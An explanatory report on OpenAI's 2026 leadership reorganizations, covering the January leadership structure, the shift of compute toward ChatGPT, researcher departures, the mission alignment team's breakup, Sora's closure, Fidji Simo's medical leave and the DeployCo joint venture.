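# OpenAI's leadership reorganizations and reported executive rivalries in 2026

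## Who ran OpenAI at the start of 2026

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had reorganized repeatedly since January and that the constant change frustrated some staff. A person familiar with the company's internal politics told the paper that executives were competing for the attention of Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Two Chinese summaries of the article differ on the number of reorganizations. *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives nearly six, and *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (龙) gives nearly five. OpenAI responded that it moves at an unusual pace and is not afraid to change its structure. The division of responsibilities in place in January 2026, before the year's changes, was less than six months old.

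OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI has no agreed definition, but it loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, quickly turned the laboratory into a consumer business. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in September 2024 and more than 3,000 by November 2025, according to an organization chart kept by The Information, a technology news site.

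### The leadership in January 2026

Nine people held the posts that figure most in the events of 2026.

| Name | Job | Arrival | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Co-founder, 2015; chief executive from 2019 | Board of directors |
| Greg Brockman | President | Co-founder, 2015 | Altman |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Applications (products and business) | August 2025 | Altman |
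| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | Before November 2023 | Simo |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer | 2024 | Simo |
| Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer | Before November 2023 | Probably Simo |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | December 2025 | Lightcap |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer | Before November 2023 | Altman |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | Before November 2023 | Altman |

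In *The Year in Big Shoes*, published in WIRED, Schiffer (2026) wrote that OpenAI now had two CEOs: Altman, who managed research and compute (the chips and data centers that AI models run on), and Simo, who managed everything else. Altman had set out this split in a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May 2025. Research, compute and the safety teams would continue to report to him, while the existing business and operational teams would form a new division, Applications, under Simo. OpenAI later renamed this division AGI deployment. However, Altman also wrote that he remained chief executive of the whole company and would stay closely involved in its key decisions.

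*The power shift inside OpenAI* (Heath, 2025), published in The Verge at the end of Simo's first week, is the source for most of the individual reporting lines. Heath expected Brockman, Chen and Pachocki to report to Altman, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, and Peter Welinder, who led work on consumer devices. Simo would manage Lightcap, Friar, chief product officer Kevin Weil, software engineering chief Srinivas Narayanan, and the heads of marketing, policy, legal affairs and human resources.

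OpenAI had not yet settled these reporting lines when Heath wrote, but later reporting confirms Friar's. Fortune (2026) stated in April that she had reported to Simo since August 2025, and asked whether this was strange for a chief financial officer when most investors expected the company to go public. The Information's chart from November 2025 likewise places Brockman under Altman. Dresser, the head of sales, joined too late to appear on Heath's list. *OpenAI Hires Former Slack CEO* (eWeek, 2025) had her reporting to Lightcap, which put two people between her and Altman. The announcement from OpenAI (2025) gave her duties as worldwide revenue strategy for business customers. It did not name her boss, but it quoted Simo welcoming her.

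Of the nine entries in the table, Kwon's has the weakest evidence. Heath did not name him, and the entry is inferred partly from the plan for Simo to oversee the heads of policy and legal affairs. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) also listed Kwon beside Friar and Dresser in describing the arrangements for Simo's leave of absence.

Journalists also disagreed about how large Simo's half was. Field (2025), in *Instacart's former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*, wrote in July that she would lead at least a third of the company. A month later Heath expected her to oversee most of its roughly 3,000 employees. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, described the division as containing every product and all business operations, which fits Heath's larger estimate better. Either way, she had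 started in August and oversaw finance, sales, operations and products, so all of them would need a new boss at the same time if she left or took leave.

Heath also thought the team would not be easy for Simo to manage, because several of its members either were already close to Altman, as Lightcap was, or had been chief executives themselves, as Friar and Weil had. This was an outside reporter's forecast, and nobody had yet described an actual quarrel, but executives were in a position to go around Simo to Altman from the beginning.

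### How the group formed

This group has its origins in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the dismissal to growing doubts among directors and senior staff. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, shared hers with members of the board. She, the chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the director Helen Toner began to document Altman's actions. Directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, so OpenAI's investors would get none of its profits. Altman said that he did not benefit from it. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever also thought Altman paid too little attention to the risks of AI and "was not consistently candid" with the board.

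On 16 November the board voted to fire Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. The decision failed because the board did not want to explain it. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. Brockman had already quit within hours of the news (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. The board reversed its decision, and Altman was chief executive again five days after losing the job.

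Brockman gave his own explanation in 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He attributed the crisis to interpersonal tensions that the leadership had failed to address early enough, and saw no direct link to the sudden success of ChatGPT. Brockman was a participant who had sided with Altman, and his account omits the question of candor. Still, it shows that one of the two most senior people at OpenAI believes personal friction among its leaders has already nearly broken the company once.

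Most of the people who had moved against Altman were gone within a year. Sutskever lost his board seat, stayed out of sight for some months, and left in May 2024 to found his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. Murati left that September. Of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, still had a board seat at the end of 2025.

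Altman and his colleagues meanwhile recruited executives from large technology companies. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story, lists among them Friar, who had run the neighborhood social network Nextdoor, and Weil, once head of product at Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, formerly of Facebook, enlarged the board over the same months. Simo joined the board while running the grocery delivery company Instacart, about a year before she became an OpenAI executive.

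According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the *Financial Times* article, Altman built a new executive team around himself after the crisis. That is about half right for the top nine executives. Simo, Friar and Dresser came from outside after November 2023, while the other six were already at OpenAI, though some of them changed rank. But the newcomers ran products, finance and sales, which a company has to get in order before it goes to investors.

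Altman had also been handing over the running of the business in stages. Early in 2025 he put Lightcap in charge of day-to-day operations, international expansion and key partnerships so that Altman could concentrate on research and products. The Verge's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as Sam Altman pivots to technical focus* described the change as a significant shuffle. By the end of that summer Lightcap had a new boss. Lessin and Efrati's *OpenAI Hires Instacart CEO Simo For Major Leadership Role* cited two people who had spoken to Altman as saying that he had no interest in running the entire company. In August 2025 Altman himself told Heath that OpenAI amounted to four companies (consumer products, infrastructure, research, and newer projects such as robots and devices) and that it was "an open question" whether he could run even one.

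Simo seemed a natural choice for the consumer part. She had worked at Facebook during its years of fastest growth, taken Instacart public and knew the advertising business. Heath saw her task as turning an unprofitable, chaotic startup into a disciplined public company. Dresser's appointment in December extended the plan to business customers. She had been chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging service, and before that had spent more than a decade building sales teams at its parent company, Salesforce.

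### Brockman before 2026

Brockman's role changed considerably over the year. He had left Harvard for MIT, then left MIT to join the payments company Stripe in 2010, and rose to chief technology officer there. In 2015, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Altman for career advice, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. Instead, he and Altman found that they both wanted to start something in AI, and Brockman became OpenAI's first chief technology officer.

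Brockman lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, according to Сизов (2026) in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The article also cites *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, which says that Brockman's contribution to projects such as GPT-4 was undeniable, but that he also stirred up competition inside the company and this helped bring on the crisis of 2023. If Hao is right, rivalry among OpenAI's leaders began well before the reorganizations of 2026.

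Brockman came back with Altman after the crisis. In August 2024, he took leave until the end of the year. He called it his "first time to relax" since founding the company (Fortune, 2024).

Accounts differ on what Brockman did next. According to Heath, he oversaw the expansion of computing capacity, including Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project. Brockman similarly told reporters in July 2026, including one from Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), that in the previous year he had been "very focused" on compute and on getting models built. The Information's November 2025 chart instead described him as spending most of his time writing code. Heath's version is more likely, because The Information repeated its description word for word in July 2026, months after Brockman had taken over product teams. The description was out of date by then and may have been for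 some time. He could also have been doing both, since by his own account he kept coding for nearly a decade after he became a manager at Stripe.

In either version, he ran no part of the commercial business in January 2026. Simo's side of the company ran products, sales and finance. A guest on *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, described his earlier position as a "big-picture role".

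### The Foundation, the company and the planned share sale

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group, which makes and sells ChatGPT. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Altman announced the plan for this structure in May 2025, the same week as Simo's appointment, and said the nonprofit would keep full voting control, according to Entrepreneur India's *Fidji Simo Appointed as CEO of Applications at OpenAI Amid Strategic Shift*. The Foundation appoints the company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, as it did in 2023. The Information listed eight directors at the end of 2025. Taylor was the chair, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them. The others were D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who once ran the Gates Foundation,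 the lawyer Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. It raises money but requires the company to publish its accounts and explain its management publicly. OpenAI, which private investors valued at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, said in June that it had made a confidential filing, a draft of the IPO documents that the US securities regulator sees before the public does. Its most relevant rival here is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was also preparing an IPO, so investors would be able to compare the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's revenue was running at a rate of about $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025,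 but Anthropic's had overtaken it. The two companies were competing most intensely for business customers, the market OpenAI had hired Dresser to win. Altman told staff to spend less time on side projects and more on ChatGPT and business customers.

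## January and February: resources move to ChatGPT and the mission alignment team is disbanded

The push towards ChatGPT began in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" shortly after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. He told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more personal and more reliable, according to The American Bazaar, and shelved commercial work on advertising, AI shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Over the next two months, people inside OpenAI told reporters that the company was deprioritizing research too.

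### How researchers get computing power

AI research needs large numbers of specialized chips, and OpenAI does not have enough for everything its staff want to try. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* described a company video from the end of 2025 in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. Criddle (2026) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project.

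Chen, the chief research officer, explained the executives' side in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview published on 1 December. He said that every one to two months he and Pachocki, the chief scientist, went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one and ranked them. He used chip allocations to show the research staff of about 500 what the priorities were. The hardest decisions, he said, were about projects that OpenAI "just can't fund right now". He agreed with the interviewer that people did everything they could to get chips out of him, including trying to make backroom deals. Both men reported to Altman, so his half of the company, not Simo's, chose which research to fund.

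Complaints about this system predate the code red. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share and got far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

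### The February report

Criddle's article appeared on 3 February 2026 and drew on 10 current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that in recent months, researchers working on anything else had often been refused their requests or given too little computing power to test their ideas. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora, which OpenAI closed that spring, felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

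A former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person, familiar with the company's research ambitions, told Criddle that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political".

Chen rejected this description, saying that "long-term, foundational research remains central to OpenAI." He said it still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. He had also told Core Memory in December that exploratory work used more computing power than training the finished models did.

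Both sides could be right, because a new way of training language models can be foundational research, and someone working on it might get plenty of chips while a colleague working on video got very few. Neither Chen nor the employees said how computing power was divided among types of project, which would have settled the matter. But some statements by OpenAI's leaders fit the employees' account. Chen told Core Memory that he and Pachocki had spent the past half year "supercharging" pre-training, the stage in which a language model acquires its general knowledge. Brockman had said publicly that serving customers was squeezing research. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that OpenAI favored language models, but much weaker that it gave up on long-term research.

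The shift also had a business case. Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital and former OpenAI researcher, told Criddle that OpenAI's real advantage was the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT and would be slow to leave, and that people were wrong to obsess over whether it had the best model. A former employee gave a different reason, saying that companies were spending so much to have the best model every quarter that they had to concentrate on what they already did well.

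OpenAI concentrated its research further as the year went on. In a June interview for Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said the company was trying to be "a little bit more directive" with computing power. He now gave large amounts to a few big bets, perhaps three to five in each research group. Managers also got smaller, flexible pools to use on ideas they believed in. A researcher with an unusual idea would probably need to persuade a manager to give it computing power from one of these pools.

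### Jerry Tworek and the other researchers who left

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, announced on 5 January that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He had been there for nearly seven years and, as TechBriefly (2026) noted, had led the development of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. He told colleagues in a memo that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

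One such type was continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to Tworek told Criddle that he had asked for more computing power and staff, that the leadership had refused, and that this had ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Zeff's Wired report, *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, also cited sources who said that OpenAI had sided with Pachocki in a dispute over research direction.

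Tworek gave a broader explanation on the Core Memory podcast a few days after he left. According to the interview summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that risky basic research was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He also argued that giving each team a fixed set of responsibilities makes it hard to do research that involves several teams. But he saw much the same problem at every large AI laboratory, where he thought very high pay made researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on uncertain ideas.

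It is not clear that ChatGPT's needs decided the dispute. People familiar with it told Criddle that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Making such judgments is part of a chief scientist's job. Pachocki had also backed a risky idea before. Chen recalled in June that many people at OpenAI had questioned the work on reasoning when the established methods were doing so well, and he gave Pachocki and Sutskever much of the credit for continuing it. That work led to o1, the model Tworek was best known for. Still, Pachocki might have been more willing to support a second unpopular idea if chips had been less scarce.

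This was a quarrel between senior people over science and resources, and one of them left because of it. None of the accounts describes it as a contest for Altman's attention.

Criddle linked two more departures to the shift to ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September 2025 and suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Both cases involve tension between research and the business, but neither is about computing credits, and Cunningham left before the code red. Of the three departures, only Tworek's is good evidence about how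 OpenAI divided its computing power.

In mid-January, a group of key employees left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI, and returned to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Barret Zoph, a researcher who had left OpenAI on the same day as Murati in September 2024, also returned around this time.

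### The mission alignment team

On the same day in 2024, Altman had announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team to promote OpenAI's stated mission. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

OpenAI confirmed the change. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was a routine reorganization of the kind that happens in a fast-moving company (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The spokesperson said that six or seven people had moved and were doing similar work in their new positions, but could not say exactly where they had gone. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the old team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". A spokesperson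 also said that this work now ran through the whole company, dev.ua reported in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*.

Some journalists mistook the team for a technical safety group, an easy mistake because "alignment" in AI research usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ropek at first described the team as OpenAI's internal unit for that work, citing passages from the company's alignment research blog and a job advertisement. TechCrunch later changed the opening, which Ftrain quotes, to say that the team communicated the mission to the public and to employees. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, mixed the two descriptions.

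The end of the mission alignment team did not mean that OpenAI had stopped researching how to control its models, because other teams did that technical work. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, names an Alignment team and a Safety Systems team, both of which were hiring.

"Support function" may slightly understate the team's work. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a public talk later in February, Achiam said that as head of mission alignment he had worked on how AI might affect international security, how charities could use it better, and which new kinds of risk existing safety frameworks might not cover. This is closer to policy research than to public relations. But none of these accounts describes the team as having any power over which models OpenAI built or released.

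Achiam's subject matter changed less than his title. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a piece for OpenAI's policy newsletter, he said that he would study how the world would change in response to AI, and that Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and for the government, would join him. The same newsletter introduced a paper on international security that the two had written with colleagues. Achiam called the job "novel and experimental" in his talk, and hoped that he and Pruet would publish something about every two weeks. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* listed him among those who had left by July.

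OpenAI called the change "routine", which is reasonable given that moving seven people is a small change for a company of its size. However, the company did not name a team to take over responsibility for the mission. If all employees are supposed to promote the mission, it is harder to tell whether that work is being done.

### A new head for the Preparedness team

OpenAI was also filling a senior safety job. Its Preparedness team, set up in 2023, assessed whether the company's models could cause severe or catastrophic harm and designed safeguards. The dangers the team covered included cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and models acting on their own, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. The team's previous head stepped down in 2025, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams.

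In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that Altman warned the job would be "stressful". On 3 February, the day Criddle's article came out, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic and that the advertised base pay went up to $555,000 a year.

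Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said that OpenAI would soon be working with extremely powerful models. He also planned to make changes across the whole company with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to prepare. The appointment suggests that OpenAI was still willing to spend money on safety while it put more into ChatGPT, but CTech reported that the company restructured the Preparedness team in the summer.

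### Who changed bosses

Only the breakup of the mission alignment team clearly changed reporting lines in these two months, since its staff joined other teams and Achiam no longer ran a team. Scandinaro's appointment put one person in charge of work that OpenAI had divided up the year before, but neither Tang nor The Decoder said whom he reported to. Safety teams belonged to Altman's half of the company, so Scandinaro probably worked somewhere below him.

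OpenAI shifted computing power towards language models, but Chen and Pachocki still decided how to divide it. Some of Criddle's sources said that OpenAI had also reorganized teams around ChatGPT, but the article does not identify the teams or their managers. Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left the company. None of the nine leaders in place in January got a new job or boss as a result of these changes.

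## March and April: three executives step back and side projects are cut

Between mid-March and early April 2026, eight of the nine leaders gained or lost responsibilities. Only Pachocki seems to have kept exactly the job he had in January.

### Simo's message about side quests

In the second week of March, Simo told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI had to concentrate on business customers and coding. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) quotes her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." A side quest is an optional task outside the main story of a video game, and at OpenAI the term meant a project outside the core business.

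Simo, Altman and Chen were among the leaders deciding what to deprioritize, and staff would hear the results in the coming weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

Altman's code red in December was a response to Google, but by March the more urgent competitor was Anthropic, which was winning over programmers and companies. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in those markets, and ChatGPT had fallen short of its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Simo wrote publicly that companies go through "phases of exploration and phases of refocus", and that OpenAI should double down on Codex, its coding agent,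 because it was starting to work. The AI Daily Brief reported that her next project was a desktop "superapp" combining ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas.

Sora was the largest cut. Field noted that OpenAI also reportedly gave less priority to an "adult mode" for sexual conversations with ChatGPT. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese overview that draws on The Information, adds that Simo scaled back Atlas and work on hardware. The outlet makes its own inference that this was connected to the April exit of Joanne Jang, who ran OpenAI Labs, a group exploring new ways for people to interact with AI.

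Simo made at least one large exception to the campaign against distractions. On 2 April OpenAI announced that it was buying TBPN, an online talk show about technology. The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* described her as the driving force behind the deal, which followed a series of public relations stumbles. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, had left in January, and 智东西 reported that TBPN's founders would advise the company on communications. Some employees at first thought the news was a late April Fools' joke. The show did, however, use almost no computing power, which was OpenAI's scarcest resource.

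### The end of Sora and the changes of 24 March

Sora used a lot of computing power. OpenAI had shown the first version of the video model in early 2024 and released a separate app in September 2025 that let people insert themselves into short clips. On 24 March 2026 the company said it would close the app, the website and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It also dropped a plan to add video generation to ChatGPT.

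Some employees had complained that Sora was a drag on the company's computing resources, according to The Information. Quartz (2026) repeated a TechCrunch figure that put the app's cost at roughly $1 million a day, while Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day. The higher figure would come to about $5.5 billion a year, more than 40% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because installs were falling. Field obtained download figures from the research firm Sensor Tower: 6.1 million in November, 3.2 million in December, 1.4 million in February and 1.1 million in March up to the announcement. The decline continued even as OpenAI released the app in new countries.

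Closing Sora also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed in December to license its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, called the agreement a handshake deal. The investment was small compared with the funding round of more than $120 billion that OpenAI was completing. The decision to close Sora appears to have come quickly. Field reported that people from the two companies had been working together on a Sora project less than an hour before Disney learned of the decision. OpenAI had published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards only the day before.

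The Sora app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The research team stayed together to work on "world simulation", models of how physical environments behave, which OpenAI hoped would help with robotics.

In his message to staff about Sora, Altman also gave up direct oversight of safety and security so that he could concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centers. The AI Daily Brief reported that safety went to Chen's research organization and security to a "scaling" organization under Brockman, and that Simo's division was now called AGI deployment. Altman's May 2025 plan to keep the safety teams under him had lasted less than a year. The report of a scaling organization under Brockman supports Heath's account that he had been expanding OpenAI's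 computing capacity.

Some employees concluded that power was moving from researchers to product managers, and perhaps from Altman to Simo, according to The Information's reporting as summarized by 智东西. The shift toward product managers is easier to support, given what researchers had been saying since January. A shift from Altman to Simo is doubtful, because Altman helped choose the cuts and kept control of the money and data centers that every other team depended on. He also announced the largest cut himself, ten days before Simo went on leave.

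### The memo of 3 April

Simo announced her leave in a memo to staff on Friday 3 April, during a company break. *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) reproduces the memo in full. The memo also covered Lightcap and the marketing chief, Kate Rouch.

| Job or area | Before the memo | After the memo | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of AGI deployment | Simo | Simo, on leave for "the next several weeks" | Her illness |
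| Products | Simo | Brockman, during her leave | Simo's illness |
| Business and operations | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser, during her leave | Simo's illness |
| Chief operating officer | Lightcap, reporting to Simo | No successor named; Lightcap moves to special projects under Altman | Lightcap's decision, according to Simo |
| Most of Lightcap's duties, including sales | Lightcap, with Dresser under him | Dresser, still chief revenue officer, reporting to Simo | Lightcap's move |
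| Government work and OpenAI for Countries (partnerships with national governments) | Lightcap | Kwon's strategy organization | Lightcap's move |
| Marketing | Rouch | Gary Briggs as interim, reporting to Kwon | Rouch's illness |

Brockman and the other three were officially filling in for Simo only until she returned, though Brockman's control of products became permanent in May. The changes that resulted from Lightcap's move had no end date. Dresser now had one person between her and Altman, down from two in January, and Kwon permanently gained the government work.

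In the memo, Simo did not put any one of the three business executives in charge of the other two. Dresser was to report to Simo, who was about to be away for weeks. Friar took on a share of operations while Altman was reportedly leaving her out of some financial meetings. OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann told Field that the company had "a strong leadership team" and could continue "with continuity and momentum". In *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, Hinchliffe (2026) thought the number of people it took to replace Simo showed how important she was.

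### Illness and choice

Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition that makes the heart race on standing and often causes dizziness and exhaustion. She had spoken about it publicly before she joined OpenAI. In the memo she wrote that she had relapsed a few weeks before starting the job, had put off tests and new treatments ever since, and had found the past month "particularly rough". 智东西 cites people familiar with the matter as saying that she sometimes missed meetings because of her health. eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role* reported that she gave up the full-time job in July, explaining that recovery would take much longer than she had expected. There is no good reason to read the leave as a cover for a political defeat, since she took it at the height of her influence, when she had just started a program of cuts that she plainly wanted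 to see through.

Rouch stepped down because of her health. She had been diagnosed with breast cancer shortly before becoming chief marketing officer and had already taken one leave, during which Briggs, a former marketing chief at Meta, filled in for her. "You can't outwork your body," she wrote on LinkedIn. She hoped to return in a narrower role and was to help Briggs and Kwon look for a permanent successor.

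Lightcap, who was not ill, had "decided to transition", Simo wrote. She said the change would let him put all his energy into complex deals, for which he had long been the company's "go-to". Her statement is the main account of his reasons. Neither Field nor Axios reported a quarrel or offered evidence that anyone had pushed him out.

Lightcap did give up a great deal. He had joined OpenAI in 2018 as its finance chief and become chief operating officer four years later. When Altman widened his duties in March 2025, Nusca (2025), in *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*, wondered whether he might be the next chief executive. 智东西 credits him with expanding the sales and customer teams from 50 people to more than 700. But by the end of 2025 Simo ranked above him, and Dresser, who ranked below him, was an obvious replacement. In exchange for most of his duties, he regained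 his direct line to Altman and received a portfolio that Quartz called loosely defined. Whether that exchange was fair depends mostly on the one project in that portfolio that Simo named.

### The joint venture

The project was a new company to help businesses use OpenAI's models, known inside OpenAI as DeployCo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described overseeing it as one of Lightcap's main tasks. The project predated his new role. On 16 March, more than two weeks before the memo, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) had reported advanced talks with the private equity firms TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital.

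Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them. They strongly influence what those companies spend on software, so an AI lab that wins over one firm may gain dozens of customers. DeployCo's investors and consulting partners together back more than 2,000 businesses, according to OpenAI (2026). The venture sends engineers to work inside a customer's organization. The engineers first look for where AI would be most useful, agree on a few of those areas with the customer's managers, and then build systems connected to the customer's data and tools.

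OpenAI already did some of this itself. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA with a credit risk analysis tool that the bank's staff had been working on for months. The engineer's redesign included AI agents that checked the work of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA later invested in DeployCo.

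The financial terms were unusually generous to the outside investors, who put in $4 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $10 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI promised them a return of 17.5% a year over five years, which on $4 billion is $700 million annually. OpenAI would contribute $500 million at first, with an option to add another $1 billion, and would hold shares with extra votes. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the investors' profits were also capped. These terms made the investment more like a high-interest loan than an ordinary stake in a startup. OpenAI would bear much of the risk and would presumably keep most of the gains if the venture did very well.

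DeployCo launched on 11 May with 19 partners and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that would bring about 150 engineers and other specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope. In *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, Dina (2026) saw the deal as a bet that helping companies use AI matters more than having better models. 赵 reported that the venture had hundreds of engineers by then but was still choosing its first customers.

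Lightcap's new job involved billions of dollars and the market OpenAI cared about most, but it was much narrower than his old one, and it is uncertain how much of the venture he controlled. 智东西 still described him as leading it in July. However, DeployCo had its own chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, who had run OpenAI's team of embedded engineers, and Dresser spoke for OpenAI in the launch announcement, according to Claw Times, a minor news site. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, reported his departure on 11 August, three months after the launch. He would probably have stayed longer if he had seen the venture as the next stage of his career at OpenAI, but he may have regarded setting it up as the whole task.

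### Weil, Peebles and Narayanan leave

Two weeks after the memo, on Friday 17 April, three more senior people announced they were leaving. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* quotes a blog post from around this time in which Altman acknowledged "an extremely intense, chaotic, and high-pressure few years". He added that OpenAI was now a major platform and needed to operate more predictably.

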